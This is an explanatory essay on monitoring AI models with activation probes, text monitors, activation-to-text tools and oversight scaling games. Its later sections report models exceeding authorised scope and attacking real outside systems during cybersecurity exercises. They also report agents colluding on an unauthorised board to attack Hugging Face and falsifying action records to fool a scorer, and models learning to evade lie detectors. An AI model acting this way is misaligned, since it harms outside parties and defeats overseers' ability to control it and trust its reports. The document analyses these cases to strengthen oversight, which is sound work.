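The Gemini probes read what a user is asking for, while a deception probe has to read something about the model's own answer. Building one requires examples in which the model is known to be lying. McKenzie and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues as showing that probes can reliably detect deception across diverse datasets. The probes that Bajwa and Poesio tested were less consistent and did much worse when the lie was in the answer itself.

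Even perfect transfer to a new subject can be misleading. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on honest and false answers to 12 questions about geography. It perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history, and probes trained on either of those subjects transferred perfectly too. But the false answers in all three subjects shared a template, so the probe may have learned to recognise it. A stricter test would train the probe on one form of deception and test it on another.

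A linear probe's perfect score on its training examples is little evidence that it has found anything meaningful. When activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a probe can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares such problems to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run so many comparisons without correcting for chance. Probes and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random parameters. A useful control is to train the same probe on a random network, or on shuffled labels, and see how much worse it does.

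### Most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs a probe on 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which are harmful. The probe detects 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If the company blocked every flagged conversation, it would block about 111 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

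A more capable but more expensive check can then review just the flagged conversations, which make up 1% of the traffic. If it detects 95% of the harmful ones with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about 86 harmful and 50 harmless conversations remain. People could review all 136.

The calculation is simpler with odds. Each check multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by its detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate:

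odds after both checks = (100/999,900) × (0.90/0.01) × (0.95/0.005) ≈ 1.7

The multiplication is valid only if the two checks' errors are independent, which they may not be. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of short, legitimate security questions. If Flash were the second check and all of the probe's false alarms were questions like these, about 1,400 harmless conversations would still be flagged instead of 50.

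The second check also can't catch anything the probe missed. In the example, ten of the 100 harmful conversations never reach it. If all 100 came in a format like the long prompts that the simplest Gemini probe missed, probably one at most would reach it. The whole system can't detect more harmful conversations than the first stage flags, so the first stage needs a low threshold, even though that produces more false alarms.

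### Sending on the uncertain cases

The Gemini system instead uses two thresholds. It accepts prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. When that model was Flash, sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone. One version also beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

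McKenzie and colleagues also found that a probe and a language model together usually did better than either alone for the same amount of compute. Adding the language model helped even when it was a worse monitor than the probe, which is good evidence that the two make partly different mistakes.

In practice, though, their rule for choosing which cases to send on would need to change. They sent the conversations whose scores were closest to the median, which works in their tests because half of the examples are high-stakes. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a conversation with the median score is almost certainly harmless, so the expensive monitor would check the wrong ones. A company would do better to send on the conversations with the highest scores.

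### More capable overseers

A prompted language model can judge requests in formats missing from a probe's training data. But running a monitor as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of every conversation. A more capable monitor can also miss more attacks. In the Gemini tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% of short attacks, nearly twice as many as Flash, though it raised fewer false alarms.

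A harder problem arises when the model being watched is trying to mislead a less capable monitor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between a Guard and a Houdini, both language models. Houdini tries to get away with something, and the Guard tries to stop it. Each model has one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the chance of winning:

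P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in 11.

The researchers then measured how these ratings change with general ability, using scores from a public leaderboard where people vote on models' answers. They expected ratings in each game to stay flat while models had too little ability to play, then rise steadily, then level off once models played so well that more ability stopped helping. A simple counting game showed all three stages.

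For four games closer to real oversight, they estimated how often the Guard would succeed against a Houdini 400 points more capable in general:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two models is arguing for the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
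| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate result is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, the Guard only has to decide whether a program is suspicious, and its low success rate fits the earlier point that a one-bit decision can be hard to make.

How a wider gap in ability affects the Guard depends on the game. In Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped the Guard win but hardly helped Houdini. In Backdoor Code, it helped Houdini more than the Guard. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

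Developers could also use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to either rating. Against a Houdini 500 points more capable, the Guard is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, there are two games, and the Guard in each is 50 points behind. Each Guard has a 43% chance of winning, so the chance of winning both games is still only 18%. With two intermediate models, there are three games to win, and the overall chance falls to 16%.

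The exact percentages deserve little weight. The researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave, and a model that learned to deceive in training may behave differently. They also assumed that each step in a chain is independent, although a model that escaped detection at one step could sabotage all later ones. Their Guards read messages, plans and code, not activations, so the results don't show how well a weak overseer would do with a probe on the stronger model.

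### Searching for failures before they happen

Overseers can also look for failures before a model's users encounter them. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes how Transluce, an AI oversight research organisation, trains investigator agents to do this. A tool called Docent first turns a loose description of a behaviour, such as "sycophancy", into a detailed rubric for deciding whether a transcript contains it. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to write inputs that produce the behaviour in another model. One agent simulated a user with depression, and a Qwen model responded by encouraging the user to self-harm.

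Rare behaviours give the agent little to learn from. If an input produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts will usually produce none, and the agent can't tell that this input is better than one that never works. Transluce's solution is to draw answers from a second model, the proposal model, that gives harmful answers more often. It then uses them to calculate a lower bound on how often the original model would give one. In its simplest form, such a bound is:

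log P(harmful answer) ≥ average of [log p(answer) − log q(answer)]

Here p is the original model's probability of giving an answer and q is the proposal model's. The average is over answers from the proposal model, which in this simple version are always harmful. Suppose there are only two harmful answers, with p of 0.00006 and 0.00004, so their total probability is 0.0001. A proposal model that gives each answer half the time yields a bound of 0.000098, which is nearly exact. The bound rises smoothly as the agent improves its input, even when the original model has not yet given a harmful answer.

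A probe detects only what its developer thought to label. Investigator agents can extend this coverage by finding situations that nobody had imagined, which could become training examples for a new probe. But an agent still needs a rubric, so it won't look for a kind of failure that nobody has described. Finding an input that triggers a failure also doesn't show how often real users write anything like it. Transluce is building simulated users to estimate that frequency, and companies with access to real conversations can measure it directly.

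### Translating activations into text

Monitors that read only text can also miss reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings strengthen the case for reading activations.

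The team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by dividing them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier. Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate activations into text, and it now runs monitors based on them in production. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

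*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns the activations at one token into a written explanation. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the explanation has to carry information about the activations. The second model recovers 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

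The explanations can reveal causes that nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. The explanations also showed that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so.

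Explanations can also be used to steer a model. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers edited the explanation to refer to a mouse and converted both the original and edited versions back into activations. Adding the difference between these activations to the model's own changed the rhyme about half the time.

Explanations can also contain false statements. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king the text doesn't mention. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens. A monitor would need to look for this repetition. If one explanation in 1,000 wrongly mentioned deception, the explanations for a harmless 2,000-token reply would contain two such mentions on average.

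### Is text low-dimensional?

Text is much smaller than the activations it describes, but it isn't low-dimensional the way a probe's score is. An explanation of 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to about 1,660 bits. A list of 4,096 activations stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. The explanation is about 40 times smaller than the list and about 100 times larger than a single 16-bit score.

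More importantly, a probe reads the same variable every time, while an explanation can be about anything. With explanations, the overseer doesn't have to choose the variables in advance, which should help coverage. However, the explanation fails to recover 20% to 40% of the variance, which could include the part that matters. It also doesn't give the overseer a single number to set a threshold on.

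Some tools fall between probes and written descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which applies one fixed linear map at each layer and produces words for the concepts the model is representing there. The lens is closer to a very large set of probes, one for each word. It can't express how the concepts are related, so the words "user", "lie" and "detect" could mean that the model is planning to lie or that it suspects the user of lying.

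An overseer can still reduce text to one variable by asking a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether an explanation mentions hiding something from the user. The overseer can change the question without training a new probe. But a reply of 1,000 tokens could have 1,000 explanations. At 100 tokens each, they would be 100 times as long as the reply, and another language model would have to read them all and would make some errors of its own.

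## Do the chosen variables keep tracking behaviour when conditions change?

The chosen variables do not reliably keep tracking behaviour when conditions change. Translating activations into text lets an overseer ask new questions, but the answers are useful only while they match the behaviour they are meant to describe. They can stop matching it when the model receives new kinds of input, when further training changes the model, or when something starts optimising the measurement. Two investigations of serious incidents in 2026 also suggest that some of what an overseer needs to know is not inside any one model.

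### New inputs

A probe learns from one collection of examples, and people may then use the model quite differently. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift.

Suppose a probe meant to detect harmful requests has instead learned to detect computer security vocabulary. Half of its training examples are harmful, and the vocabulary appears in 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. A security company then starts using the model, and all its employees' requests contain the vocabulary. The probe now raises an alarm on every request, so its alarms no longer help separate harmful requests from harmless ones, although neither the probe nor the model has changed.

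That failure is easy to notice because the number of alarms jumps. A shift is harder to notice when the behaviour depends on a combination of variables. Suppose an agent disobeys if it deletes a file the user asked it to keep, or keeps a file the user asked it to delete. If users in the training data always ask to keep their files, a probe that reads only whether the agent deletes the file detects disobedience perfectly. Once users start asking for deletions, the same probe flags agents that obey those requests and passes agents that don't.

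Retraining a linear probe on all four combinations doesn't fix this. The obedient cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the disobedient cases are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both pairs average (0.5, 0.5), so subtracting one average from the other leaves no direction, and any straight boundary misclassifies at least one case. A nonlinear readout, a + b − 2ab, classifies all four correctly. A linear probe at a later layer could too, if the model had computed the mismatch by then.

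Real models store some information in ways that one direction can't capture. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. With Monday at 0°, each day is about 51° further round. The cosine of the angle, which is a projection onto one direction, is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't distinguish them, just as the cosine of butane's twist angle couldn't distinguish its two gauche states. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and use it to add. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text along a curve.

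Two directions capture the whole circle, so these findings are stronger evidence against single-direction readouts than against low-dimensional readouts in general. Days and numbers also have an obvious cyclic or ordered structure, and it is much less clear whether honesty or intent has a comparable one.

### A changed model

Developers often keep training a model after building a monitor for it. Suppose the monitor reads the toy direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), but after fine-tuning, misbehaviour follows (0, 0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.64. If the activations vary equally and independently in every direction, this is also the correlation between the monitor's reading and misbehaviour, so the reading accounts for 0.64², or about 41%, of the variation in misbehaviour.

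The threshold can fail even when the direction is still right. Suppose harmless conversations score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which 1% of them exceed. If fine-tuning raises every score by 0.5, false alarms rise to 3.4%. If it lowers every score by 0.5, false alarms fall to 0.2%, but the probe misses more harmful conversations.

Directions seem to transfer better than thresholds. Trait directions from early in pretraining still steered the finished OLMo model, and the English Assistant Axis steered Qwen in other languages where the threshold set in English was badly wrong. Refitting a probe after each round of training takes little computing, but it needs fresh examples, because a probe that detects the old model's lies may miss the new model's.

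### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A small model shows how. Suppose a probe's reading m is the sum of a model's true tendency to misbehave, g, and an error, e:

m = g + e

Both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance, and they are independent. That makes g and e interchangeable, so on average each contributes half of any reading:

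expected g = m/2

A reading of 4 therefore goes with an expected g of 2. The probe exaggerates, but it is informative.

It stays informative if a developer uses it only to choose among finished models. If g and e each have a variance of 1, the lowest of 100 independent readings is about −3.5 on average, so the chosen model has an expected g of about −1.8. Choosing by g itself would give −2.5, so the noisy probe delivers about 70% of the possible improvement. (It does worse if e occasionally takes extreme values and g doesn't, because the most extreme readings are then mostly error.)

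Training can create new errors, whereas choosing among models can exploit only existing ones. Suppose training has to bring a reading of 4 down to 0, and lowering e is ten times easier than lowering g. The easiest solution is to lower e by 4 and leave g unchanged. The expected g is still 2, even though a reading of 0 corresponded to an expected g of 0 before training. If training brings every response's reading to 0 this way, the probe can't distinguish dangerous responses from safe ones.

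The result is less extreme if each further reduction takes more effort than the last. If the effort is 10 × (reduction in g)² plus 1 × (reduction in e)², the solution that takes the least effort lowers g by 0.36 and e by 3.64. Misbehaviour falls slightly, but the reading makes the problem appear to be gone.

In experiments, training a model against a monitor can teach it to satisfy the monitor while it continues to misbehave. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector that reads activations to help label training data. In some settings, the resulting models evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. But the same training produced honest models when the detector caught enough of the lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original predictions. These results fit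 the small model, since a more accurate detector leaves less error to exploit and the penalty may make the reading harder to distort.

Developers can also keep some monitors out of training. That protection weakens if they discard every model that a held-out monitor flags, adjust the training data and try again. Over many rounds, this also optimises against the monitor, though more slowly than training against it directly.

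### Tests that the model recognises

A model may behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected tests.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. In 1,000 tests, it misbehaves 20 times, or 2%, compared with 10% in ordinary use. A probe built from these tests might detect only whether a situation seems real to the model. It would still catch all 20 failures, because they all occur in the 200 tests that the model took for real situations, but it would also raise 180 false alarms. In ordinary use, where everything seems real, it would flag every conversation.

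A perfect test score is similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If a test like this had 300 independent cases and no failures, the true failure rate would probably be below 1%, but only for cases that the model treats the same way as the test cases. The system card cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh this result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

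The card also has a section on "verbalized metagaming", OpenAI's term for written reasoning in which a model considers what will earn it a good grade or reward. A monitor that reads the reasoning can detect metagaming only when the model writes it down.

### When a model thinks reality is a test

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In each run, a single model instance worked alone.

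Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying case, kept writing that it was in a simulation. The researchers showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly stated that the systems were real at about 1% of its actions.

An overseer might conclude that the variable to watch is whether the model believes its target is real. To test what drove the behaviour, the researchers edited the records of three of the incidents and reran the models from chosen points:

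- At one decision point, evidence of reality raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It took out-of-scope actions in about 45% of runs either way. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet did stop that course of action, although 22% of runs then looked for a simulated alternative.
- An internal research model, similar in ability to Mythos 5, backed off in 5.5% of reruns from the point where it had recognised a real company. It backed off every time when the researchers inserted the thought that the target was real, and never when they inserted the thought that it was simulated.
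- Claude Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real. It acted against the target in about 69% of reruns, and more evidence of reality hardly changed that. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

Measuring this belief would therefore have been useful for the research model, less useful for Mythos 5, and nearly useless for Opus 4.7, where the belief that mattered was about permission. No single variable explained the same kind of failure in all three related models.

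The influence of an instruction also faded quickly. When the researchers waited until immediately before Mythos 5's next action to remind it which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time. This fell to 40% when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action. Forecasting its behaviour would require knowing what it had recently been doing as well as what it had been told.

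### Did an internal variable signal the problem?

The researchers later found hints of doubt in Mythos 5's activations. They applied natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, to the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the explanations indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. A second tool measured how closely activations resembled those that usually precede particular words. In sentences that called the environment simulated, it detected words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in comparable sentences.

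Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt. The second signal would make a poor alarm because seeing it at one position multiplies the odds by only 1.4. To use the first signal, an overseer would need to know how often the explanations wrongly mention reality when a model is actually in a simulation.

A cruder internal measure, the cyberattack probes in Anthropic's production safeguards, would have worked much better. The probes flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three incidents that the researchers studied closely, and in ordinary use a single flagged turn is enough to end the session. But many of the flags came before the models had reached the internet, because the assigned exercise was itself an attack. The probes detected hacking in general but did not pick out the step from authorised to unauthorised hacking. Anthropic leaves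 them off in cybersecurity tests because they would flag so much of the intended work.

The researchers also tested monitors that read text:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack probes, turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Monitor that blocks dangerous actions, actions blocked | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Monitor that reviews records afterwards, actions flagged | About 1% | Incident flagged | About 50% during the attack |

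The last monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the actions as having no real stakes, but when the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50% of them. Removing the research model's reasoning would have made the monitor less likely to flag the incident, because it did so only after the model had written about the harm it had caused. Neither including nor excluding the reasoning works for both models, so an overseer would do better to run the monitor both ways and investigate disagreements.

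Tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When the researchers later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as at least partly fake. The exercise was in fact simulated, so it is unclear how well the newer models' lower rates would carry over to the real internet.

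### A variable that belongs to the group

All of those readings come from one model at a time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although OpenAI had intended them to work in isolation on separate cybersecurity tasks. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents shared an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

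Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the program that scored their work. They believed that it would read the record of their actions, so they put a lot of effort into falsifying that record. They showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning. If so, this supports keeping some measurements out of training. (The agents were also mistaken about the scorer, which didn't check their records at all.)

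METR's investigators worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and they report no readings of its activations, so their work doesn't show whether a probe would have detected the attack. The text did contain many warning signs. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing partly because its peers were doing it. But a probe for lying to people might not have flagged the attack, because the investigators found frequent reasoning about getting past automated checks and only rare, weak reasoning about hiding from humans.

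Willingness to join was a property of each model, but the scale of the attack depended on the connections between agents. Suppose an agent that hears from a participant has a 1% chance of joining. If each participant's messages reach 50 agents, each participant recruits half an agent on average, and the activity dies out. If they reach 200, each recruits two, and the activity grows. Only the number of agents reached differs between the two cases, and no probe on a single agent would measure it.

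The real agents were far more willing to take part than that. The share of agents on the board who joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent confirming a breakthrough. This share acted much like an order parameter, low while the agents worked on many projects and high once most had turned to the attack. An overseer could calculate it from messages and network records without reading any activations.

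Watching each agent for attempts to cheat on its own task would also have missed part of the activity, because some agents risked their own success by running experiments to gather information for the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

Anthropic later tested single models in a simplified simulation of the attack, where they could find notes from other agents. None of its current production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. This is good evidence that training affects whether an individual model will join in, but it doesn't show how hundreds of copies would behave when they can respond to one another.

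In OpenAI's case, one early sign of trouble did come from the agents as a group. Their combined traffic caused an outage in a shared software service on 4 July, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of the service and restarted its experiments on 7 July. By the following evening, agents had set up the message board they would use for the attack.
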